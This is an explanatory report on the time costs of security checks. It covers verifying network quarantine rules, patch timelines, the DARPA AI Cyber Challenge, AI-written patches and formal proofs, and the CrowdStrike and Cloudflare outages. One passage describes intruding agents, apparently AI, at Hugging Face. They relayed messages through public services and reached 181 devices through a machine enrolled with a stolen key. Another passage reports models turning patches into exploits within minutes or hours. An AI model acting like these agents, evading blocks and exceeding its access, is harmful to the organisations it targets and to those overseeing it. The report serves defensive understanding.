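Large operators took an early interest in such checks. Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, proposed a competing method in *Real Time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis* (2013). In the same year, Microsoft began using an automated prover to check firewall rule lists in its Azure cloud. Amazon Web Services offers customers Reachability Analyzer, which works out from the configuration whether one machine can reach another, without sending any packets. Another of its tools analyses access policies in a similar way and can find storage that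 outsiders can open. However, the published check times of microseconds come mostly from researchers replaying recorded data on a model of a network. A company also has to collect the current rules from all its devices, and the result doesn't reflect any changes made after that.

### A quarantine that cuts off the backups

A correct check can pass a harmful rule. In an invented example, an alert points to a server whose address ends in .20. The server belongs to a group of sixteen addresses, .16 to .31, all connected through one switch. The intruder may already have reached the neighbouring machines, so an AI system drafts a rule telling the switch to drop every packet sent to or from an address in the group.

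The company's backup server, .25, is in the same group but has its own line to the switch. The existing rules send packets for .25 down that line and packets for the other fifteen addresses down a shared line. The new rule overlaps with both, so the program divides the group's incoming traffic into three classes: packets for .16 to .24, for .25, and for .26 to .31. It traces each class and finds that all three now end at the switch. It does the same for packets leaving the group.

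The draft stops .20 from exchanging packets with the rest of the network, which is what the AI system was asked to do. But it also stops the company's database, elsewhere in the network, from reaching the backup server. Somebody notices and proposes an exception that allows all packets to and from .25. That lets backups resume, but it also gives the infected server a path to them.

| Property to check | First draft | Exception for all traffic of .25 | Exception only for traffic between the database and .25 |
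|---|---|---|---|
| .20 and the rest of the network cannot exchange packets | holds | holds | holds |
| No packet goes round in a loop | holds | holds | holds |
| The database can reach the backup server | **fails** | holds | holds |
| .20 cannot reach the backup server | holds | **fails** | holds |

Missing one night's backup is usually a bearable mistake, but losing all the old backups may not be. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now search for backups and delete them, so that the victim has to pay or rebuild.

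With only a few classes, the program could test each draft in about a millisecond. It would find the mistakes only if someone had included the last two properties in its list of checks. A general check for black holes couldn't replace them, because a blocking rule drops packets on purpose and would always fail that check.

Writing down every connection a company needs is a large job that few companies will manage during an attack. It is easier to compare the network before and after the change. The engineer lists the connections that should disappear, and the program reports any others that would disappear too. In the example, it would report that the database is about to lose its connection to the backup server, even if nobody had thought of backups. It would also report every harmless server in the group, and in a large network a person could take much longer to read the list than the program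 took to produce it. Companies can shorten this work by marking essential connections in advance.

### What the check cannot tell

The program treats the alert as correct. If .20 was never infected, the company has taken a healthy server out of service, even though every property in the table can still hold. Finding out whether the alert was right may mean reading logs or phoning an administrator to ask whether they logged in at four in the morning, and that call takes far longer than the check.

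A company can still isolate a machine before it knows whether an alert is genuine, if a mistaken block would cost little. Suppose one alert in fifty is genuine, an intrusion would cost $1 million, and isolating the machine at once would prevent it. Isolation then prevents an average loss of $20,000 per alert. If an hour without a test server costs $500, the company should let software isolate it immediately and have a person check the alert afterwards. An hour without the payment system might cost $100,000, so it makes sense to wait for better evidence before isolating that. These numbers are invented, and real companies rarely know theirs well. But a rough ranking of machines by the cost of an outage is enough to decide in advance which ones software may isolate by itself.

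The program also has no information about how much the lost connections matter. Engineers can estimate this by running a new rule in a mode that only records which packets it would have dropped. An hour of recording at noon will show which customers would lose service but will miss a backup job that starts at two in the morning. Engineers could instead roll the rule out in stages, but the intruder can then carry on in the part of the network that the block doesn't cover yet.

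At Hugging Face, the agents passed messages through well-known public services, including datasets on the company's own site, and used more than a hundred single-use addresses on one of these services. Blocking a single address would have achieved little, and blocking the services entirely would have affected the company's own users and staff. A program could have shown exactly which machines would lose their connections to those services, but managers would still have had to decide whether stopping the agents was worth the disruption.

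The model of the network may also omit the path the intruder is using. On the Saturday evening, the agents used a valid key to enrol a machine they controlled in Hugging Face's private company network, and the next day they reached 181 enrolled devices through it. Such private networks send encrypted packets over the ordinary network, so in a model of the ordinary network alone, the traffic looks like permitted traffic between permitted machines. A program using that model can correctly report that a quarantined server has no ordinary route to a device, even if the intruder can reach the device through the private network. Defenders would also have to find out that somebody had stolen the key, and then revoke it.

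## Patching a newly disclosed software flaw

Blocking an intruder's route through a network does not fix the flaw that let them in. That requires a change to the program itself, called a patch. The person who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the program's vendor or volunteer maintainers. They then have a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a patch before the finder publishes the details.

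During that period, only people who have found the same flaw themselves can attack it. Releasing the patch ends this protection, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and use the differences to locate the flaw. Attacks are therefore possible both before the release, when most of the checking has to be done, and after it, when users have to install the patch.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

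Exploiting software flaws was the most common way into the networks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, accounting for 32 per cent of intrusions. Kutscher puts the estimated mean time to exploit for that year at minus seven days. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) describe this measure as the average time from the patch to the first observed attack, so a negative figure means that, on average, the first attack came before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023.

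A negative figure means that the average first attack came before the patch, but some patches can still arrive in time. Suppose attackers first exploited four out of ten flaws 40 days before the patch and the other six 15 days after it. The average is minus seven days, yet an owner who installed each patch within two weeks would have been safe from attacks on those six flaws. The patches for the other four would come too late only for the early victims. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited.

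Lbath and colleagues, some of whom work at the US standards institute NIST, compared Mandiant's series with a catalogue kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their first public record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA had listed between 24 and 30 per cent by the day of that record, with no trend over the years. The two sources measure the delay from different events, and a few very early attacks can lower an average without changing the median. Both sources suggest that many attacks come within days, but only Mandiant's series suggests that they are coming sooner.

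Researchers have shown that attackers could be much faster. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, downloaded the changes made by several security patches for React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. This used to take experienced engineers days. This is one man's account of one case, but Lbath and colleagues list similar demonstrations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits for browser engines from public patches, and GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of Firefox using information that was public when each came out. Attackers don't yet seem to work at this speed on a large scale. In 2026, exploit code appeared in public a median of five days after the flaw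 was recorded, compared with one to two days from 2020 to 2025.

Flaws are also becoming harder to keep secret until a patch is released. When Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Shortly afterwards, Hyunwoo Kim found a flaw in the Linux kernel and agreed on five days of secrecy with the organisations that distribute Linux, so they could prepare patches together. Other people who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

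The harm from a slow check therefore depends on how many other people know about the flaw. While the flaw is secret, another day of testing does users very little harm. In a case like Kim's, each extra hour of testing leaves every user exposed for an hour longer.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best figures for how fast AI systems can produce a patch come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of computing time and $50,000 in credit for language models.

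The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They made most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on older ones, so that a language model couldn't just recall a published fix. Depending on the task, the systems had 12 hours to search an entire program or six hours to examine one recent change.

A patch earned up to six points, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two. The points available for each fell steadily to half by the deadline. A team with half its submissions wrong lost only about 6 per cent of its score. A maintainer would probably mind wrong patches much more, so the competition may have encouraged teams to check less than they would in normal work.

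The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give the total as 70, a figure the organisers later corrected. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's first count, and produced patches for 11 of them.

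Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal a year earlier. Each successful task cost about $152 on average, whether it was a patch, an input that triggers a flaw, or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, though this also covered the systems' other work.

### How the patches were checked

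The systems tested their patches before submitting them, so the 45 minutes cover both drafting and checking. DARPA does not give the two separately, but the systems' code and the organisers' records allow a rough estimate. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed both sources in *SoK*, a study of the competition (not the review by Lbath and colleagues with the same short title).

The checks had three steps. The first was to apply the patch and build the program, which turns its source code into something that runs. The second was to see whether the flaw could still be triggered. The organisers replayed every triggering input that any team had submitted, along with their own, so a patch that stopped only one team's attack would fail. The third was to run functional tests, which check that the program still does its normal work.

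Building took between 16 seconds and just over eight minutes, depending on the program. Replaying an input is usually quick, but some flaws don't show up every time. One program crashed only on the second run with the same input, and several systems threw away a correct finding because they had tried it only once. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default. Some teams added their own checks. Shellphish, for example, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, feeding it many altered inputs to see whether any still caused a crash.

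One round of automatic checks therefore takes minutes, and on a large program the build alone can use up most of that time. A system often needs several rounds, because each time a patch fails, the system has to redraft it and build the program again. Team Atlanta, the winner, gave its system 30 minutes for each flaw. For one flaw in Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code, the build took most of the half hour and the system ran out of time. Zhang and colleagues found that one of the team's patching agents could fix this flaw without the time limit.

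### Patches that passed and were still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two fairly simple AI agents, both running on a language model from February 2025. Each agent received the triggering input and the crash report, so it only had to write the patch. Two people reviewed the patches that passed the build, the replay and the functional tests. They found that 20 of 53 were wrong for one agent and 26 of 57 for the other.

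This review took two person-weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is about 45 minutes for each of the 110 cases, roughly the average time the competing systems took to submit a patch.

Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting how many times it could run. Others broke something that the tests didn't cover. A patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the conversion of each pixel depends on its neighbours. Another patch removed a line that released memory, so the program would use more and more of it.

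The competing systems mostly did better. Team Atlanta's patches were 84 per cent accurate and Trail of Bits' were 79 per cent accurate. Shellphish, which filtered its patches strictly, submitted no inaccurate ones. Two teams had accuracy rates below a third, largely because their systems submitted bursts of invalid patches for one or two tasks.

Human maintainers make such mistakes too. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. If an attacker put a file named `../escape.txt` in an archive, the library wrote it outside the target folder, because the two dots mean "one folder up". In 2016, the maintainers added a check that the file's full path began with the target folder's path.

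That check compared only the opening characters of a file's path. If the target folder was `/tmp/x/target`, a file at `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` passed, and the library wrote it outside the target folder. The maintainers took more than nine years to make the check match the folder's whole name. During that time, replaying the original attack would have made the flaw appear fixed.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that two patches can pass the same replays and tests even though only one repairs the cause of the flaw. Iranmanesh and colleagues try to tell such patches apart by attacking them. In their system, one AI agent writes a patch, and a second looks for another way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program. Whenever the second agent succeeds, the first has to block the new attack as well.

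A system that pairs a patching agent with an attacking agent was tested on 101 known flaws in C and Java programs. In 41 per cent of the runs, the attacking agent found a new exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. The system's finished patches blocked 84.7 per cent of a separate set of attacks that neither agent had seen, compared with 78.1 per cent for patches from a single attempt by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The second round of attack is worth the time, but about 15 per cent of the separate attacks still got through, and an unsuccessful search for an exploit doesn't prove that none exists.

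### AI patches in 2026

Newer systems write patches that people accept and keep. Lbath and colleagues report that Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. They also give a rollback rate of 0.53 per cent in September 2026 for Defense Factory, a service that OpenAI runs for selected partners. The figure comes from OpenAI and mainly reflects patches that broke something, so the 2016 patch for plexus-utils, which broke nothing anyone noticed, would have counted as a success.

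AI systems can also backport patches, which means adapting an existing patch to older versions of a program that people still use. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), the best tool, PortGPT, produced patches that blocked the attack and passed the tests in 36 of 45 cases. Linux maintainers accepted all the backports that PortGPT's developers submitted for the kernel.

Much less is known about how well AI systems can check patches. Lbath and colleagues call fixing and checking the least measured part of the field. On one benchmark of real security fixes, a language model agreed with a careful human reader 85 per cent of the time. Such a model could help a maintainer decide which patches to read first, but it disagrees too often to replace the human reader.

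Patches are now drafted faster, but they do not yet reach users noticeably sooner. In a sample of 1,417 cases published by the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to vendors, the median time from report to patch stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The Initiative gives vendors 120 days, so the median may reflect the deadline more than the amount of work. Google's Chrome browser has fewer delays, and its patches are ready sooner. In 2026, its developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, and in 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

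Projects that lack Google's staff struggle more to fix reported flaws. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,216 reports directly, and they had fixed 165 of the flaws, or 5 per cent. Some of the reports were recent or concerned minor flaws, but maintainers also have to decide whether each reported flaw is real, whether the patch suits the program, and when to release it. They also have to check any draft patch that an AI system attaches to a report. The number of reports is growing. Public records of new flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026.

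### What a proof would add

Replays and fuzzing cover only the inputs that a person or program has tried. A proof would have had to account for the sibling folder in plexus-utils. Producing such a proof involves writing a specification, finding the proof and checking it by computer, and these three steps take very different amounts of time.

Finding the proof used to take the most effort. The original verification of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That is one person-year for every 435 lines of C. The proofs now fill about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of the kernel. At that rate, nobody could prove anything about a patch during an attack unless most of the proof already existed.

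Checking a finished proof is mechanical. The checker tests each step and rejects the proof if any step fails, whoever wrote it, much as a Vigilante machine could test an alert without trusting the sender. A language model can therefore keep guessing without any risk that a bad proof is accepted, which makes finding proofs unusually well suited to AI.

Models have quickly become better at formal verification. DafnyBench contains 782 programs with specifications but without the hints a proof tool needs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best model restored enough hints for the proof to succeed in 68 per cent of the programs when the benchmark came out, and in 89 per cent in a later test. Writing both the program and the proof was harder. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) mentions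 a benchmark of more than 12,000 such problems. Models at first solved only 27 per cent of those in Lean, a widely used proof language.

The benchmark VeriContest, from May 2026, allows a comparison of the separate jobs. It consists of about a thousand programming-contest problems, each with a description in English, a specification that experts have reviewed, a correct program and a proof. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models in the original test, had these success rates on its first attempt:

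| Job | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Write the program | 92% |
| Write the specification from the description | 48% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 14% |
| Do all three from the description | 5% |

By October, the weakest of the single jobs, proving that a given program meets a given specification, had become close to routine. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, built a tool that translates each program and its specification into Lean, turning the specification into one or more theorems. An AI agent then writes the proofs, which Lean checks. The agent may not change the program or the theorems. With Claude Opus 5.5, the tool proved all 1,325 theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, nine out of ten took less than nine minutes, and the slowest took 70 minutes.

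These times include the official checks, and a typical proof passed its first check. So checking a proof for a program of this size takes less than three and a half minutes, and probably much less.

The jump from 14 to 100 per cent is not a fair measure of progress, since GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof while the agents could correct theirs after seeing Lean's error messages. The agents also used a newer model and a different proof language. But when Serbanuta and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 with the benchmark's original procedure on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, it failed on only one, so the newer model probably accounts for much of the gain. These results still need independent confirmation, because the team was testing its own product.

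Contest problems are also short and self-contained, and experts had already written the specifications. GPT-5.5 wrote fewer than half of the specifications correctly. A mistake in a specification is worse than a failed proof, because the computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Real systems are harder to verify. In the seL4 study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, and it proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems about the kernel. The best earlier result was 27.06 per cent, on a different set of 340 theorems. The model received the definitions and smaller theorems that each proof depends on, which people had written over many years. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example of an seL4 theorem that language models could not prove even after several rounds of error messages.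 A larger current model might do better on these theorems, but even proving every seL4 theorem would help little with a program that lacks such definitions.

Companies have nonetheless begun to use AI-written proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues have applied their tool to software for the Solana blockchain since June 2026. Lbath and colleagues cite a vendor that reports proofs for 239 functions in 123 software libraries. These proofs show that the functions cannot crash on inputs up to a limited size. Not crashing is a modest requirement, but it is the same for every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for each one.

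### Proving a one-line patch

Many security patches need to establish something almost as simple. The following invented program has the same kind of flaw as the one Slammer used. It copies a name from an incoming message into a space of 128 bytes without checking the length. An AI system adds the second line:

```
char name[128];
if (len > 128) return ERROR;     // the patch
copy len bytes from the message to name;
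name[len] = 0;                   // marks the end of the name
```

The patch is still wrong, even though the program builds, a replay of the attack with a 400-byte name now ends in an error message, and the functional tests, which use ordinary names of 10 or 40 bytes, all pass.

The specification is that, for every possible message, the program writes only to positions 0 to 127 of `name`. After the new line, the length can be anything from 0 to 128. Copying fills the positions from 0 to one less than the length, so it never goes past 127 and meets the specification. The last line writes to the position equal to the length, which is one byte too far when the length is 128. The attempt to prove the patch correct fails at this line, and an automated prover can report 128 as the length that breaks it.

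Replacing `>` with `>=` fixes the flaw. The length is then at most 127, so both writes stay inside the space and the proof is complete.

A patch that rejected every message would also meet this specification, so the specification needs a second sentence: for every name of up to 127 bytes, the patched program does the same as the old one. This is easy to prove because the new line does nothing unless the name is too long. As with blocking rules, comparing the program before and after the change avoids having to list everything that should keep working.

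Comparing whole numbers in this way is routine for automated provers and should take seconds. Opus 5.5 took about two minutes on a harder task, proving that a short program correctly reverses the digits of a number, including cases where the result is too big to store. On these figures, a proof would add little to the eight minutes a large program can take to build.

In a real program, the proof must also account for where the length comes from and whether another part of the program can change it. Lbath and colleagues consider proofs for large existing programs an unsolved problem.

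A short patch can need a long specification. The plexus-utils patch, also one line, is meant to keep the program from writing files outside the target folder. Provers have no built-in definition of a folder, so somebody would first have to describe how the operating system reads a path, including links that lead to a different folder, and then check that the description is correct. The check on the name's length can start at once because the prover already has an exact definition of a byte's position in memory.

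### From a verified patch to a patched machine

Installing a patch often takes far longer than any of these checks. A patch for programs on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of the machines, according to research cited by Lbath and colleagues. They also cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which silent automatic updates reached half the machines in 27 days and manual updates took 41. According to Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, organisations had completely dealt with only 26 per cent of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

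Suppose the automatic checks and human review of a patch take two hours in total. An installation time of 27 days is more than 300 times as long. If an attacker can turn the patch into an exploit in 30 minutes, half of the machines are exposed for almost four weeks, and cutting the check from two hours to one would hardly change that. For most patches, installation now takes much longer than verification.

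Verification can still be the main delay when the vendor runs the software itself, as with a website, and can update every copy within hours. It also matters more when attackers are already using a flaw that has no patch, because the two hours then add to the installation time for every user, including those who install patches on the first day.

Part of the delay in installing a patch is a form of checking. Beattie and colleagues advised administrators to wait as long as a bad patch was the greater risk, and many still wait to see whether others run into trouble. The risk of a bad patch may be smaller now than the 18 per cent in their sample. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of automatic security updates to the libraries that programs depend on, in which 3 per cent of updates prevented the program from building. Updates can also go wrong in other ways that are harder to notice. But if 3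 per cent were the whole risk, and a break-in did ten times as much harm as a bad patch, administrators following Beattie's rule would install at once whenever the chance of a break-in was above 0.3 per cent.

A proof that a patch leaves normal behaviour unchanged would give administrators one less reason to delay installing it. It would not help a company that doesn't know which of its machines run the program, or a hospital that can restart a device only at night. Organisations like these need temporary protection until they can install the patch.

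Anand advises administrators to stop saving patches for a monthly maintenance day, and Lbath and colleagues recommend installing updates by default. Both would considerably shorten the time machines stay exposed. But if every machine installs a patch on the first day, no early users can warn the rest about problems, and any fault the vendor's checks missed reaches everyone at once.

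## Emergency updates that caused outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Some defences already reach every machine on the first day. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which watches customers' computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows machines. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made many of them unreachable for 25 minutes while protecting them against a flaw in React. Both companies released new software in stages, but the outages came from changes to settings, which they considered safe enough to send everywhere at once.

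### The rule CrowdStrike's validator passed

New versions of Falcon go first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, the company sends out small files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. In *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a hearing on the outage, the CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers testified that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day, each to all customers in one session. CrowdStrike did not treat them as code because they contained only settings.

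The 19 July update concerned named pipes, which programs on a Windows machine use to exchange data. Intruders use them too, and according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, the update was aimed at malicious pipes that the company had recently seen in common tools for controlling hacked machines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February, when Falcon became able to inspect pipes. A definitions file listed 21 pieces of information that a rule about pipes could test, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for almost five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never looked for the missing one.

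The tests had the same gap, because all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard there and the stress test in March used a rule that matched anything. Four rules released to customers in March and April also had the wildcard and worked as expected. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the stress test and the four successful releases among the company's reasons for trusting the July update.

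One of the two new rules in that update required a particular value in the 21st field. The Content Validator, a program that inspects each file before release, checked the rule against a specification in which Falcon would supply 21 values, and passed it. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator. Running the same check more often would not have helped, because the specification was wrong.

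The next time Windows notified Falcon about a pipe, the program looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20 and tried to read from an invalid address. An ordinary program would have crashed alone, but part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole machine crashed. The mistake is much like the one in the invented patch that wrote one byte past the end of a name. A single line comparing the entry's number with the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one on 25 July.

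Loading the new file on a Windows computer running Falcon would have been an even simpler check. Windows programs use pipes routinely, so the computer would probably have crashed within minutes. CrowdStrike tested each type of rule when it created the type, but did not run every new rule this way.

### Why recovery took days

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. This rollback, a return to the last version that worked, protected machines that came online later but did little for those that had already crashed. Falcon starts early when a computer boots, to catch malicious programs that try to start before it. A machine that crashed at that point could not stay up long enough to download the corrected file.

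GeekWire reported that the first remedy was to start each machine in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the faulty file by hand. Microsoft released a USB recovery tool the next day, but SecurityWeek noted that it required administrator rights. Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi said at the hearing that the right technician could take days to arrive in rural areas. CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on 22 July, and Meyers credited it with most of the recovery.

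By the evening of 24 July UTC, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was more than 97 per cent of what it had been the week before, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Recovery to that level took more than 100 times as long as withdrawing the update. The percentage includes machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in use was lower.

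Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total. The affected machines were concentrated in large organisations, including airlines, banks and hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to check 2,232 US hospitals and found failures at 759. Among the services whose recovery they timed, 58 per cent were back within six hours, but 8 per cent were out for more than two days. Some of the failed services supported patient care directly, such as fetal monitoring and access to scans. The internet scans couldn't show whether staff had a workaround, so the study doesn't establish whether patients were harmed.

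### Cloudflare's second change

The React flaw, known as React2Shell or CVE-2025-55182, let anyone run code on a vulnerable web server by sending it one request, without logging in. Cloudflare's filter sits between such servers and the internet. The company learned of the flaw from partners and had a blocking rule in place at 17:00 GMT on 2 December, the day before the public announcement (Cloudflare, 2025).

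The filter held only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's content in memory for inspection. Applications built with Next.js, a framework based on React, accept up to one megabyte by default. An attacker could presumably have evaded inspection by putting 128 kilobytes of harmless data before the attack. Cloudflare's engineers therefore began raising the filter's limit to one megabyte, using the system that releases changes gradually.

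During this rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing filter rules could not handle the new size. They didn't need the tool then, and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off through a different system, which sends a setting to every server within seconds.

The tool was run by a rule that triggered a second set of rules. The off switch correctly made the software skip that rule, but a later step still tried to record the second set's results in a place that existed only if the rule had run. The software stopped with an error, and visitors saw a blank page. The bug was years old. Engineers had used the switch many times, following a standard procedure, but never on this kind of rule.

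| Time (UTC) | Event on 5 December |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers switch off the testing tool |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts; Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

Cloudflare (2025) reports that the affected customers accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic it handles. TechInformed names the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai among the sites that became unavailable. Detection took three minutes and the rollback about one. The 21 minutes between them made up most of the outage. Cloudflare admits in *Code Orange* (2025) that its own security systems had kept staff from reaching the tools they needed.

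Only an older version of the software, written in the language Lua, failed. Its replacement is written in Rust, whose compiler performs a simple formal check and rejects many programs that mistakenly use a missing value. But a programmer can still tell a Rust program to crash when it hits an error, and an instruction of this kind helped cause a longer Cloudflare outage on 18 November.

### How many machines a trial run needs

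A staged rollout turns the first machines to receive an update into a trial run. How many it needs depends on how common the fault is. If a fault crashes a share *p* of machines while somebody is watching, the chance of seeing at least one crash among *n* machines is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose an update crashes one machine in 1,000 within an hour. If the company installs it on 100 machines, the chance of seeing a crash in that hour is only about 10 per cent. The company needs about 3,000 machines to raise that chance to 95 per cent. For rare faults, the number of machines needed for a 95 per cent chance is roughly three divided by the fraction that crash.

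Longer observation can replace some of the machines if the fault strikes at random and at a steady rate. The following numbers give a 95 per cent chance of at least one crash:

| Machines that crash per hour | Machines needed for one hour | Machines needed for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 125 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 12,500 |

Computers also crash for other reasons, so one crash is weak evidence that an update is faulty. If one in 1,000 computers normally crashes each hour and the update doubles that rate, a group of 3,000 would have six crashes in an hour instead of three, which could easily be chance. With 20,000 machines, the company would expect 20 crashes normally and 40 with the fault. If it stops the rollout at 30 crashes, it catches the fault about 95 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm about 2 per cent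 of the time. Distinguishing the fault from ordinary crashes therefore takes nearly seven times as many machines as the group of 3,000.

Testing an update on more machines does not help find a fault that appears only under particular conditions. If the update breaks a job that runs on the last day of the month, a test on the 19th will miss the fault, even on a million machines.

The two real faults were far easier to find. Even if the CrowdStrike rule had crashed only half the machines that received it, testing it on five machines would have given a 97 per cent chance of seeing a crash. At Cloudflare, if 28 per cent of requests in a mixed sample fail, ten requests give a 96 per cent chance of seeing an error.

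A trial can catch a fault only if it includes the kind of machine that fails. Testing CrowdStrike's update on Macs would not have revealed the fault. Cloudflare's fault affected only customers who were on the older software and used its Managed Ruleset, a set of filter rules for paying customers. Cloudflare often releases software first to users of its free service, who have a separate ruleset, so a first stage limited to them would probably have missed this fault.

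A large first stage in a rollout finds rarer faults but harms more people when the fault is common. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1 per cent of the machines that eventually crashed, it would still have brought down 85,000. A better rollout would start with about ten test machines for ten minutes, which is enough to catch a fault that hits nearly every machine, and then monitor 3,000 customers' machines for an hour. Those two stages would delay an update by 70 minutes, slightly less time than CrowdStrike took to withdraw its faulty update.

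### What waiting would have cost

A criminal who moves to a second machine in 29 minutes would do so well before 70 minutes had passed. CrowdStrike built its business on reacting faster than intruders, and Meyers told Congress that customers who postpone updates go without the latest information about threats.

A rough calculation with Beattie's rule shows how close this trade-off could be. The insurer Parametrix, cited at the hearing, put the losses from the outage at $5.4 billion. If CrowdStrike had sent out 11 updates a day for ten years, or about 40,000 in total, and one had caused this disaster, the average loss would be $135,000 per update. If a break-in costs $1 million and delaying every update would have prevented the disaster, the delay would save money only if it let through fewer than about 1.5 extra break-ins a day among all CrowdStrike's customers. The true number is hard to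 estimate from outside, so the case for making every update wait more than an hour is weaker than the scale of the outage suggests. The case for testing each update for ten minutes on ten machines is very strong, because that check would have caught this fault and costs almost nothing.

Cloudflare's first React rule was more urgent. Amazon saw Chinese state-linked groups trying to exploit the flaw within hours of the announcement, according to Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025). Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports 582 million requests that matched its rules between 3 and 11 December, with a peak of 12.7 million in one hour. Many came from security companies scanning for vulnerable servers, so the total is not a count of attacks. If the rule had reached customers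 a day after the announcement, unpatched servers would have been exposed while attackers were already searching for them.

The larger memory limit mattered much less. Of the requests Cloudflare measured, 99 per cent were no bigger than 66.5 kilobytes, about half the old limit. Cloudflare measured only requests that the filter recognised, so the figure may leave out attacks designed to get past it. But Cloudflare had already decided that the larger limit could be introduced gradually, and switching off the testing tool was no more urgent than the change it was meant to support.

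Fast global release can undo a bad change as well as block new attacks. Cloudflare ended the outage within a minute of reversing the change because its system sends settings everywhere at once. A staged rollback would have kept some sites offline for longer. A company therefore needs a slow route for new settings and a fast one for returning to settings that have already worked. The network had never run with the kind of rule involved in the 5 December outage switched off, even though switching off a tool looked like a return to something safe.

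### Changes after the outages

CrowdStrike now treats content updates as code. It tests each new rule separately, and the validator no longer accepts a rule that needs more information than Falcon supplies. An update goes first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters, then to other customers. At each stage, CrowdStrike waits to check for crashes or false alarms. Customers can delay updates further or refuse them. Meyers said that CrowdStrike cannot override their choice, even for an urgent threat, so each customer now has to weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of a break-in.

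Symantec, another security company, had already used this remedy. Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that a faulty Symantec update had crashed Windows machines in 2007. The company responded by releasing updates in steps and developing a way to automatically return a computer to a working state.

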